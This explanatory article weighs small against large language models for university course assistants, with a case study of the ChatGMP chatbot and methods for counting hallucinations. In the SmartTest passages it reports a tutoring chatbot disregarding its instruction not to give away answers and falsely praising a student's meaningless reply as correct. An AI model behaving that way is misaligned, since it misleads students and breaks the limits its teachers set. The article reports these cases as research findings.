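# Small models that avoid errors or large models that write better: choosing the language model behind a course assistant

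## The choice, and the argument for a smaller model

A course assistant is a chatbot that a teacher or university sets up for one course. Students can type questions at any hour and get an immediate answer. They ask about the course's content and its administration. *Answering Students' Questions on Course Forums Using Multiple Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes the same two kinds of question on online course forums, which growing enrolment has strained. In *Jill Watson*, Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024) give an example of an administrative question. When asked "When is Mini-Project 2 due?", their assistant at Georgia Tech gave a date and time, explained where to submit the code and report, and cited page 13 of the syllabus. In *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance*, Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala (2025) asked their assistants about content. They asked what an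 eigenvalue is (in linear algebra, the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it), and then how eigenvalues relate to machine learning.

The question about the deadline has one right answer, found in one document, and a student who is given the wrong date can miss the assignment. There are many correct ways to answer the eigenvalue question, and how useful each one is depends on what the student already understands.

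Whoever sets up the assistant has to choose a language model. A small, tightly limited model may rarely say anything false but often answer poorly, while a larger one understands questions and writes better but may make things up. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*, Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026) chose the small model for ChatGMP, a chatbot at the Technical University of Denmark, and later doubted the decision.

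### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts 1,000 English words at roughly 1,300 tokens. Given "The report is due on", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Monday" and close to zero for "purple". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A 200-word answer takes about 260 repetitions of this process.

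The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is like a position on a map with many dimensions. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* explains that words and sentences with related meanings lie near one another on this map. The calculation also takes account of context, so the "bank" where a fisherman sits leads to different continuations from the "bank" that a customer enters.

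The model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. During the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer.

A model's size is its number of parameters. FLAN-T5 base, the model inside ChatGMP, has 250 million, according to *Transformer models* (2023). Katharakis and colleagues use models they call small, with 7 to 17 billion by their count, and compare them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they put at about 200 billion. Qwen3.8-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* treats the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family as the small one. Two people who recommend a small model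 may therefore mean models that differ in size a hundredfold.

A model with more parameters can store more information from its training data. A single parameter count can mislead, though, because some large models use only some of their parameters for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which stores knowledge in 47 billion parameters but computes with 13 billion at a time. Ability also depends on more than size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation while the model answers. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. A small model from 2026 may therefore write far better than one of the same size from 2022, when FLAN-T5 appeared.

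### Why fluent text can be false

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or has no support in the material it was given. ("What counts as a hallucination in a course answer, and how it is counted" covers the harder question of how to count them.) The basic cause lies in pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text isn't labeled true or false. The model is trained on examples of fluent language and learns to produce more of it.

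Some things are easy to learn this way. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times. A person's birthday follows no pattern, and if it occurs once or never in the training text, the model has little to go on except what birthdays generally look like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a theorem. They use the model as a judge: it sorts plausible statements, half of them valid and half erroneous, according to how probable it finds each one. They then prove that, for a model trained on error-free text,

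error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ,

where the error rate is the chance that the model generates an error, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday, 364 wrong dates stand against a single right one, so the middle term is small as well. With no pattern to learn, the judge does little better than a coin, the misjudgement rate approaches one half, and the bound approaches certain error. For spelling the misjudgement rate is close to zero and the bound says almost nothing. In a simplified setting they also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

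The due date of Mini-Project 2 is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. If the teacher set it last week, it wasn't in the training data of any model, large or small. The definition of an eigenvalue, however, is in every linear algebra textbook. A model without the course documents can therefore explain the mathematics well but can only guess the deadline or abstain (decline to answer). Later training removes many of these wrong guesses, but not all.

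The wording doesn't reveal the error. Sharpton and colleagues note that the same process produces true and invented sentences, so both are equally fluent (natural and well formed) and equally confident. A person who is unsure of a date, by contrast, tends to hesitate, and a student can hear the hesitation.

### Looking the answer up first

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model the facts it is missing when a student asks a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used Wikipedia as the source of those facts. A course assistant uses the syllabus, slides and notes instead.

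A program prepares the documents once. It cuts them into short passages, which are 100 words long in the system of Lewis and colleagues and at least 500 characters long in Jill Watson. Neighbouring passages in Jill Watson overlap by half so that a sentence near a cut keeps its context. An encoder, a separate model used only for this step, turns each passage into a vector, and the program stores the vectors.

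When a student asks something, an encoder turns the question into a vector too, and the program looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| |p|),

which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The program pastes the closest passages into the model's input beside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Jill Watson takes the twenty closest and gives the model five at a time until it finds an answer.

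This helps a great deal with deadlines but does not end hallucination. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the search may find no relevant passage, or the model may misread the passage it gets. The model can also still draw on knowledge stored in its parameters. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their model answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They reasonably count this as an advantage. A teacher who wants answers only from the course material may see it differently, since a model that can answer from outside the passages can also introduce errors that way.

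### Returning, rewording, composing

An assistant can produce its answer in three ways, each with a different risk of error. The first is to return a stored answer. The first Jill Watson did this for course rules. Its makers arranged the information in a table, by assignment or exam and by type, such as deadline or submission policy, and the program looked up the entry. Staff have approved every word of a stored answer, but it may be out of date or answer a question the student did not ask.

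The language model behind a course assistant can reword a retrieved text. The newer Jill Watson runs on ChatGPT, which is instructed to use and rephrase only the passages it receives and to admit when they do not contain the answer. ChatGMP also rewords answers that teachers gave in earlier years. In rewording, a model can drop a "not" or merge two dates, making the answer false even when the source is correct.

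The assistant can also compose text that isn't in any document. Katharakis and colleagues tell their assistants to lead students through a problem without solving it, and no lecture slide has the steps for the particular matrix a student has typed in. Explaining something at the student's own level nearly always means composing new text.

The size of the model is a separate decision from how it answers, although people who argue for small models tend to treat the two as one. Jill Watson uses a large model only for rewording, while Katharakis and colleagues let small models compose answers. A *restricted assistant* answers only from course material, whatever the size of its model. The makers of a *correct-only assistant* put truth first, accepting that it will answer fewer questions or sometimes give irrelevant answers.

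### Five premises

Small models have attractions that have nothing to do with truth. They cost less, use less energy, and run on a university's own machines, which keeps students' questions private. PeteChat, a course assistant that *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes, runs on a university's own computers for instance. The argument from errors is a different one, and it needs five premises:

1. A wrong answer harms a student more than a missing or unhelpful one.
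2. Students will not catch wrong answers.
3. A smaller model makes fewer of them.
4. The loss in answer quality costs little learning.
5. Students will use the assistant anyway.

A little arithmetic shows how they depend on one another. Count a right and useful answer as 1, a missing or unhelpful one as 0, and a wrong one as −L, a scoring that Kalai and colleagues also use for testing models. An assistant that answers a share r of questions rightly and a share w wrongly is then worth r − Lw per question. If the larger model makes more errors, the smaller one is the better choice when

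L > (r_large − r_small) ÷ (w_large − w_small).

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the large model gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and the small one gets 60 right and 2 wrong. The small model gives 6 fewer wrong answers but 30 fewer right ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than 30 ÷ 6 = 5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Premise 1 is about L. A student new to a subject builds on what the assistant says, whereas a student who gets no answer can ask the teacher. Premise 2 raises L, because an error does little damage if the student spots it, but students ask about things they do not yet know, which makes errors harder for them to spot. The evidence on both premises is in "Whether students notice wrong answers, and what the errors do".

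The argument depends on premise 3. If the small model makes as many errors as the large one and gives fewer good answers, the large model is the better choice however harmful errors are. The reasoning for the premise is plausible. Caccavale and colleagues expected a small model to stay close to the text it receives. OpenAI adds that a small model may find it easier to recognise its limits, since a model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. "Whether a smaller model makes fewer errors" tests the premise.

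Premise 4 concerns the 30 good answers that the small model fails to give. Defenders of the small model can reply that students do most of their learning when they work on the material themselves, and that fluent explanations may only make them feel they have understood. The trials that bear on this are in "What students learn with fixed answers and with generative assistants". Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the formula counts only the questions that students ask the assistant. It is tested in "What students expect as public chatbots improve".

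### The case for the larger model

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes, but it would be no use to a class. Students come to an assistant because they have not understood something, and they often word their questions badly because they have not yet learned the proper terms. An assistant that needs those terms fails the students who need it most. Relevance, whether an answer addresses the question asked, is also part of safety. If a student asks whether late work is accepted and the assistant replies with the deadline, the reply is true, but the student may well conclude that late work is not accepted.

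Premise 3 is also disputable. A model that misreads a question or a passage will give a false answer without inventing anything, and larger models tend to read better. Protection from false answers may come from the instruction to use only course material, the citations that students can check, and the option to abstain. A teacher can apply all three restrictions to a large model. If they work there, the choice between truth and quality largely disappears, which is why "Answering only when confident" comes before any comparison of sizes.

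A course offers many chances to correct a mistake, in the lecture, the textbook and the marked assignment, which can limit the harm. Even Kalai and colleagues, who want fewer hallucinations, consider small mistakes in helping students study less serious than an overstated limit on an elevator's capacity sign. A student whom the assistant has failed twice can also easily switch to a public chatbot that has neither the syllabus nor the teacher's limits. Choosing the model that makes fewer errors may therefore lead students to read more errors overall.

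## ChatGMP: a small model in a Danish master's course

Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) is the set of rules that drug and food companies follow to keep every batch safe and every step on record. The Technical University of Denmark has a master's course on GMP, and the teachers added a role-play during the Covid-19 pandemic. Groups of four or five students audit (formally inspect) Pharma A/S, a fictional drug company. They prepare questions beforehand, have 45 minutes to ask them, and try to collect as many documents as possible. Then they write a report on whether Pharma A/S would be a sound business partner.

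At first a teacher always played the company. There were too few teachers to do this for every group, so the course admitted only 120 students a semester. Caccavale and colleagues built ChatGMP to take over this role for some groups.

Playing Pharma A/S is an unusual way to test a model's truthfulness. In *Chatgmp*, an early outline of the project, Gargalo, Gernaey and Krühne explain that the teacher playing the company gives accurate answers where a document exists and vague ones where it does not, and leaves the students to think about what that means. A correct answer from ChatGMP therefore matches what teachers have said in that role, even when they were evasive. No textbook describes the company's cleaning procedures, so a model without the stored material can only guess at them, as it would at the due date of Mini-Project 2. ChatGMP is a reasonable test of a correct-only design for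 facts of that kind, but a poor one for explanations, because students seldom need them from a company they are inspecting.

### How ChatGMP answers

The developers recorded about 35 audits that three teachers gave in 2022 and 2023, and turned the recordings into pairs of questions and answers (Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues, 2026, *Avatar-Based Conversational AI Assistants in Engineering Education*). They first planned to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on the course material. Instead, they left the model as it was and had a program look up the recorded answers.

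Suppose a group asks, "Can we see your procedure for cleaning the tanks?" The program compares this question with every question in the collection by cosine similarity, picks the closest one, say "How do you clean your equipment?", and retrieves the teacher's reply to it. The group's question and that old reply go into the prompt, and FLAN-T5 base writes the answer. The same team used this pipeline to build a chatbot for questions about fermentation, and *FermentAI* (2024) gives its instruction as "Based on the HISTORICAL ANSWER, please answer this QUESTION".

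The search compares a new question with those from earlier groups, so it works only if an earlier group asked about much the same thing. It returns the best match even if that match is poor. The prompt contains one question and one old reply, with nothing from earlier in the conversation. Most of the students' later complaints stem from these three limitations.

### Why the developers chose a small model

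The developers put correctness ahead of generative power and chose a small model to reduce hallucinations. They also had a limited budget and few GPUs, and wanted fast replies.

The developers compared FLAN-T5 base with LLaMA 2, a model from Meta whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters, 28 times as many as FLAN-T5 base. They gave each model ten student questions, each with the teacher's answer as context, and scored the output against a reference text. Cosine similarity was 0.68 for FLAN-T5 and 0.72 for LLaMA 2. BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, was 0.39 for FLAN-T5 and 0.33 for LLaMA 2. An answer took 19.0 seconds with FLAN-T5 and 38.9 seconds with LLaMA 2 on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

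The difference in speed is the clearest result. A group with 40 questions would spend just under 13 minutes waiting for FLAN-T5 and 26 minutes, more than half the audit, waiting for LLaMA 2. That is a good reason to prefer the small model, but it doesn't show that its answers are more accurate. On the ten questions tested, the two text scores favor different models, each by a few hundredths.

Neither of them would register a hallucination anyway. If the teacher said "We review the cleaning procedure every two years" and the model writes "every three years", seven of the eight words are right and both scores stay high, but the answer is false. A correct paraphrase in fresh words would get a much lower BLEU. And where the reference is the same old answer that the model has just received, a program that copied it out word for word would get full marks. (The weakness of such scores in general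 belongs to "What counts as a hallucination in a course answer, and how it is counted".)

*FermentAI* compares how three sizes of FLAN-T5 defined stationarity, a property of data recorded over time. The stored answer said that stationary data keeps the same statistical properties, and that non-stationary data has properties that change. FLAN-T5 small, with 77 million parameters, returned only the part about non-stationary data, which is true but defines the opposite property. FLAN-T5 base copied the first sentence of the stored answer and most of the second. FLAN-T5 xl, with 2.85 billion parameters, defined stationary data in its own words. Yet over ten questions, xl's average cosine similarity to the stored answers was 0.82, about the same as small's 0.83 and well below base's 0.94.

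ChatGMP's developers counted all three answers about stationarity as correct, in the sense that none of them is false. They use the word the same way when they describe ChatGMP's answers as correct.

### What the students thought of it

Students first used ChatGMP in spring 2024, when three groups volunteered. The developers surveyed these groups and the students who had a teacher, and repeated the survey in spring 2025. In autumn 2025, the developers ran a crossover study where the same students audited both a teacher and ChatGMP. The table gives average ratings from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

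| Who played the company | Students who answered | Happy with the experience | Quality of the answers | Would recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, spring 2024 | 14 | 4.29 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| ChatGMP, spring 2024 | 13 | 4.23 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| Teacher, spring 2025 | 13 | 4.69 | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| ChatGMP, spring 2025 | 18 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 4.22 |
| Teacher, crossover | 6 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.50 |
| ChatGMP, crossover | 6 | 3.17 | 2.33 | 2.50 |

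In both springs, students rated ChatGMP somewhat below the teachers on all three questions. The only statistically significant difference was in 2025, when students were more willing to recommend a teacher than ChatGMP (p = 0.011). In *ChatGMP*, their first paper on the chatbot, Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2025) also found no significant difference between the information that teachers and ChatGMP provided. With only three groups using the chatbot, though, a test could easily miss a large difference. The 13 ratings from 2024 are also not independent, because the members of each group shared one conversation.

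The developers report that satisfaction with ChatGMP rose between 2024 and 2025, but the evidence is thin. ChatGMP's rating for answer quality rose by 0.13, while the teachers' rose by 0.21. Average happiness with ChatGMP fell from 4.23 to 4.17. More students gave it the top mark (39%, up from 31%), but more also gave it a 2 or a 3. With fewer than 20 students a year and a typical spread of about 0.8 points, changes this small mean very little.

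The crossover went quite differently. Six students from another master's course took part, in two groups of three. By then ChatGMP had a new interface, accepted spoken questions and could read its answers aloud, but the students still rated its answers at 2.33, against 4.33 for the teacher's. (The study's running text gives 3.17 and 4.50, but those are the table's figures for happiness.) Four of the six preferred the teacher, and two thought both were good.

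The developers compared the ratings with a Mann-Whitney test, which gave p = 0.008 for answer quality. That test assumes two separate sets of people, and here the same six people gave both sets of ratings. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is suited to paired ratings, works from the difference between each student's two marks. Even if all six students favour the teacher, the smallest p-value it can give is

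2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031,

so the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. The direction is hardly in doubt, however. The Mann-Whitney test sets each of the six ratings for the teacher against each of the six for ChatGMP, counting ties as half, and the teacher won 34.5 of the 36 comparisons.

To explain why these students were so much harsher, the developers point out that the students worked half-time in companies and had taken part in real audits, whereas the spring students were new to the subject. Another possible reason is that these six could compare ChatGMP with a teacher doing the same job, while the spring students had tried only the version they rated. Six people are too few to tell which reason matters more. If the comparison matters more, the spring ratings were friendly partly because those students didn't know what a better answer would have looked like.

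### True answers to a different question

Both kinds of students made similar complaints. Questions had to be short and exactly worded. One student found that ChatGMP did not connect "document" with "procedure", and another had trouble until the group replaced "program" with "protocol". Slightly different questions got identical answers, and rephrasing did not always help. Follow-up questions failed because ChatGMP had no memory of the conversation, so students had to repeat the context each time. Sometimes it answered with an accurate but irrelevant statement about Pharma A/S.

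The retrieval step and the prompt seem to have caused much of the trouble with ChatGMP, though the developers blame its weak understanding on the small size of the language model. The encoder and the cosine search pick an old reply before FLAN-T5 receives anything, so when they picked the wrong one, a larger model would have received it too. Two questions matched to the same old question bring up the same context, which would explain the identical answers. The chatbot lacks memory because its prompt leaves out the conversation.

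A larger model might still have helped in one way, by recognising that the old reply did not fit and telling the student so. Students wanted ChatGMP to show how certain it was instead of giving unrelated answers, and one suggested that it ask for a clearer question rather than reply "Yes, of course".

That last reply is a problem for the idea of a correct-only assistant. "Yes, of course" may have been true when a teacher said it in 2022 about, for example, training records, but it is false as an answer to a question about something that Pharma A/S does not do. The design limits what the model can invent, but the model can still give a false answer if it matches a new question to a reply that was written for a different one. The developers describe the unrelated answers as factually correct. They do not report how many replies were true or false, so nobody knows how close ChatGMP came to being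 correct-only.

In an audit, an irrelevant answer can cause problems even if it is true. Auditors should report when a company cannot produce a document, so a group that asks for a procedure and gets an irrelevant answer has to work out whether Pharma A/S has no such procedure or ChatGMP failed to address the question. Students usually reworded the question and asked again, which used up some of their 45 minutes. One student found the constant rewording stressful, although less stress was one of the reasons students gave for choosing the chatbot.

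Students liked that ChatGMP supplied documents quickly and left a written transcript, while the groups with a teacher got an audio recording. They could also discuss an answer among themselves before asking the next question, without feeling rude. Some called the chatbot honest. One group wondered whether it was more honest about the faults of Pharma A/S than a real person would have been, which would be a drawback in an exercise about seeing through evasions.

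### The grades

Grades at the university run from 2, the lowest pass, to 12. In 2024 the students who used ChatGMP averaged 6.8, and the course as a whole averaged 7.9. In 2025 the figures were 8.7 and 9.1. The course averages include the users, so the gap between users and everyone else must be wider than it looks. If s is the share of students who used ChatGMP,

average of the others = (course average − s × users' average) ÷ (1 − s).

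Three groups of up to five students used ChatGMP in 2024. If 15 of the 120 students in the course used it, and the course average covers all of the students, the non-users averaged about 8.1, 1.3 points more than the users. For 2025, the same calculation gives non-users an average of about 9.3 if a third of the course used ChatGMP, or 9.2 if only the 18 survey respondents did.

ChatGMP did not necessarily lower anyone's grade, because the students chose it themselves. Some were curious about a new tool, and some were uncomfortable with questioning a teacher. The developers suggest that students who want a top grade may prefer a teacher to something untried. If so, the users would have had lower grades even if they had audited a teacher, but the developers had no earlier grades to check this against. Members of the same group also tended to get the same final grade, so the 2024 average for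 users depends on about three groups, and one weak group could pull it down.

The way the course was graded is another reason to doubt that ChatGMP lowered grades. In 2024 the audit report counted for 25% of the grade. If the final grade was a weighted average, users' reports alone would have had to score about 5 points lower (1.3 ÷ 0.25) to produce the 1.3-point gap. That is half the distance between a bare pass and the top grade, and the developers thought ChatGMP had given its groups what they needed to write a good report. In 2025 the report was pass/fail and did not count towards the grade, yet users still had a lower average. Users may have learned less during the audit and done worse on the rest of the assessment as a result, but a difference between the students who chose the chatbot and those who did not seems a more likely explanation.

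### The change of mind

By March 2026 the developers had begun to doubt that a smaller, less powerful model, chosen to keep answers correct, was still the best strategy. Better models kept appearing, and students who now used ChatGPT regularly found ChatGMP poor in comparison (see "What students expect as public chatbots improve"). The developers announced that they would replace FLAN-T5 with one of the latest models and add to the stored answers.

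They did not claim that students would learn more from a larger model. They warned that longer, more fluent answers could give an illusion of better knowledge, and that hallucinations remained a serious risk in teaching. Although they had to choose a model for their own course, they left open which kind is better. They wanted research comparing learning outcomes with a small model, whose answers are correct but sometimes beside the point, and a powerful one that is more likely to hallucinate.

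In June 2026, *Benchmarking generative AI on fermentation knowledge* (Caccavale, Krühne and colleagues, 2026) gave some support for the switch. It tested five commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Mistral Small 3.2, on 118 questions and found their answers satisfactory for teaching. Two stronger AI models graded the answers. Such judges tend to favour models from their own developer, though an earlier check against human experts supported the method. The larger limitation is that good answers about fermentation, which textbooks cover, do not show that a model will keep to the stored facts about the fictional company Pharma A/S.

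The upgraded ChatGMP went into use in spring 2026, in a course that now had 270 students. It still used retrieval and ran on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. After the model failed on one of the audit days, the developers added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a backup. Students could also choose an avatar, a talking figure on a screen, which used an OpenAI model. Of the 55 groups, 27 audited a teacher, 12 audited ChatGMP and 16 audited the avatar.

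Students rated the quality of ChatGMP's answers at 4.00, against 4.16 for the teachers. A year earlier the ratings had been 3.67 and 4.00, so the gap had halved. This is consistent with the new model having helped, but only 13 ChatGMP users answered the survey, they had again chosen the chatbot themselves, and the interface had changed as well.

Having to repeat questions was still a problem. Among those 13 users, 69% had to do so to get what they wanted, compared with 40% of the students who had a teacher. Caccavale and colleagues suspect that the speech recognition transcribed some questions incorrectly. That may be part of the reason, but students were already rewording their questions before ChatGMP had speech recognition. The search for a matching old question may also be a cause, since the upgraded version still used it.

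The avatar had no such search. Instead, its makers gave the model a long back-story containing the facts of the case. Only 36% of its users had to repeat questions, but users rated its answers at 3.50, significantly below the teachers'. The developers think the back-story left out some replies and details. If they are right, the stored answers contributed a good deal to ChatGMP's quality, whichever model reworded them, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

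The developers did not measure accuracy in this run, so it is unknown whether the upgrade to the larger model made ChatGMP less truthful. None of the 13 users called its answers misleading, and three were unsure. That is weak evidence, because students who know Pharma A/S only through ChatGMP have little to check its answers against. Some users of the two AI versions did worry about hallucinations and wrong answers.

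They do report results from a multiple-choice exam, which covered GMP in general and nothing about Pharma A/S. Of the students who had audited a teacher, 93.0% passed, compared with 84.9% of the 53 who had used ChatGMP. The developers put this down to chance, since the differences between teacher, chatbot and avatar were not significant (p = 0.181). That is possible, but the sample is too small to rule out that the chatbot did harm. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in ChatGMP's favour to 19 points against it. Once again, the students had also picked their own auditee. In future runs, Caccavale and colleagues plan controlled comparisons that directly measure learning and the accuracy of the answers.

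## What counts as a hallucination in a course answer, and how it is counted

Caccavale and colleagues called ChatGMP's unrelated answers correct because they were judging whether the answers were true, but students complained that the answers weren't relevant. An error count depends on which kinds of failure it includes, so a comparison of small and large models must first define them.

### Five ways to judge an answer

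An answer is true if it matches the facts, faithful if it agrees with the text the model received, and relevant if it addresses the question. It is complete if it includes everything the student needs to act on it. It is sound teaching if it helps this student learn at this moment, which may mean giving a hint and holding back the rest.

A statement counts as a hallucination if it is untrue or unfaithful to its source, and it can be one without being the other. In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues give an example from feedback on project reports. A model advised a student to show the code in a larger font. The font was in fact small, but the model had received only plain text, with no information about font size, so its advice was correct only by luck and was unfaithful to the source. Jia and colleagues count such statements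 as hallucinations, along with those that contradict the source, such as a suggestion to add a table of contents to a report that already has one.

An incomplete answer is harder to notice because it may contain no error. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a statistics exam. Several students correctly picked the measures of central tendency from a list. GPT-4 explained to some of them why the option they had left out, the standard deviation, did not belong, but told others only that their choices were right.

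Four awkward cases show how the five standards separate.

| Case | True | Faithful | Relevant | Complete | Sound teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer to another question | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| An answer taken from last year's syllabus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The full solution when the student wanted a hint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Praise for a student's answer that the model misread | Only in part | To the notes, but not to the student's message | Yes | Yes | No |

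ChatGMP sometimes produced the first kind of answer. The outdated syllabus is a different problem, because the model works as intended and the student still gets the wrong date. Choosing another model won't prevent that, so staff have to update the documents.

The other two cases come from *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (Alimardani and Jane, 2025), which tested a law chatbot called SmartTest with students in Australia. The researchers had instructed the chatbot never to give away any part of an answer, but it frequently named the next element of a criminal offence before the student had tried to find it.

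In another conversation, SmartTest praised a correct answer and then asked what sentence reduction an offender gets for pleading guilty at least 14 days before the trial. The student typed "yay", apparently in reply to the praise. SmartTest called this absolutely correct and added that the reduction is 10%. Its statement of the law matched the question, but its assessment of the student's reply was false.

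Even if a correct-only assistant returns stored replies word for word and staff keep them up to date, it can guarantee at most truth and faithfulness. It cannot guarantee relevance or completeness, because these depend on how a reply fits a question, and staff cannot check the stored replies against questions nobody has asked yet. Sound teaching also depends on the student. If a language model rewords the stored replies, as in ChatGMP, truth and faithfulness need measuring too.

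### Similarity to a reference answer

The cheapest way to measure quality is to score an answer's similarity to a reference answer, as ChatGMP's developers did. The formula for BLEU shows how far such a score can stray from the truth. For each length n from one to four words, a program computes pₙ, the share of the answer's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

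where b equals 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, in which case it is smaller.

Suppose the reference is "The report is due on Monday 12 May at noon" and the model writes "The report is due on Monday 19 May at noon". A student who relies on this answer hands in the report a week late. Nine of the ten words match, as do seven of the nine two-word sequences, five of the eight three-word sequences and three of the seven four-word sequences. The score is (0.90 × 0.78 × 0.63 × 0.43)^(1/4) = 0.66, well above the 0.39 that FLAN-T5 averaged in ChatGMP's test.

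Another model writes "Hand it in by midday on 12 May". This is true, but it shares no run of three words with the reference, so p₃ is zero and BLEU is zero too. (Many programs add a small correction to avoid exact zeros.)

Cosine similarity depends on how a program turns sentences into vectors. If the program counts words, the answer with the wrong date gets 9 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.90 and the true answer gets 3 ÷ √(8 × 10) = 0.34. An encoder trained on meaning would give the true answer a higher score, because it places "midday" close to "noon". But it would also place the two dates close together, so the false answer would still get a high score.

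Jia and colleagues note that earlier research found only a weak correlation between such scores and human judgement.

### Human graders and automatic checks

A person who knows the right date sees a wrong one at once, so researchers usually judge other ways of counting hallucinations by comparing them with human grading against known answers. (The graded questions for Jill Watson are in "Answering only when confident".) Human grading takes a lot of time and works best when there is only one right answer. With explanations, graders have to decide whether a simplification is still true, and they often disagree.

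Jia and colleagues measured this disagreement on 1,430 sentences of feedback, in which about 29% contained a hallucination. Two people labelled the sentences, and their agreement was 69% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of each label at random. If both flagged about 29% of the sentences, p_e is 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.59. A kappa of 0.69 then means they agreed on 87% of the sentences and disagreed on 13%. There were almost half as many disputed sentences as hallucinated ones, so a difference of a few points between two assistants may be due to who did the grading.

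Software can check faithfulness without a reference answer. In natural language inference, a model receives the source text and one sentence of the answer, and judges whether the source implies the sentence. A general chatbot can make the same judgment when prompted. Jia and colleagues tried both and scored them with F1, an average of precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated sentences that the checker flags). On hallucinated sentences, the standard inference model reached 39%. The best checker, a version of GPT-3.5 trained further on human labels, reached 57%. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 43 of every 100 hallucinated sentences and wrongly flag 43 sound ones.

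Automatic graders have improved a great deal since then, at least on questions with short answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark 58,752 responses against known answers. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, then reviewed the responses marked wrong and found only 3% of them possibly right. The review did not cover responses marked right, so it could not detect wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

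Even a perfect check of whether the source text supports an answer would pass an outdated answer from last year's syllabus or a true answer to a different question. It would also flag a correct explanation that the model added from its own knowledge. A large model that adds true background to the lecture notes therefore looks worse on such a check than a small model that copies them.

### Errors that students report

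Students can log the errors they find, as they did at Stanford (see "Whether a smaller model makes fewer errors"). A log takes little effort and covers the questions students really ask, but it contains only the errors they notice and bother to report. Suppose a clumsy assistant makes errors in 2% of its answers and students report half of them, while a fluent one makes errors in 4% and students report a quarter. Both logs would show errors in 1% of answers.

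Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that were easy to spot, such as an English word in a German sentence or the rejection of an obviously right answer, from wrong explanations in convincing language. This suggests that a student log would contain mostly obvious errors and miss the convincing ones, which probably do more damage.

Student satisfaction ratings cannot replace a log for counting errors. In the same study, 93% of the students who responded rated the feedback as rather or very useful, although about one message in fourteen contained an error.

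### Audits of real messages

In an audit, researchers read the messages that an assistant wrote for real students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports 5 factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model (see "What students learn with fixed answers and with generative assistants"). The detailed coding covered messages that human tutors had changed, so it could have missed errors in messages that tutors approved unchanged.

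Alimardani and Jane audited SmartTest in criminal law tutorials at the University of Wollongong in late 2023. SmartTest ran on GPT-4, and its hidden instructions contained the questions and a guide to the answers. Students talked to it in five rounds, each with different material, for up to ten minutes at a time. The researchers counted the conversations that contained at least one error.

| Round | Type of question | Conversations | With an error | Share |
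|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem scenario | 39 | 17 | 43.6% |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 23 | 53.5% |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 15 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Short answers | 26 | 7 | 26.9% |
| 5 | Short answers | 32 | 2 | 6.3% |

The SmartTest study defined errors broadly, as incorrect information, confusing feedback, and any reply that failed to properly correct a wrong or partial answer. It also counted replies in which SmartTest wrote "That's correct!" and then gave a different, correct answer, since a student might stop reading after the praise. It did not count replies that gave away the next step or asked several questions at once, although the researchers considered both problems.

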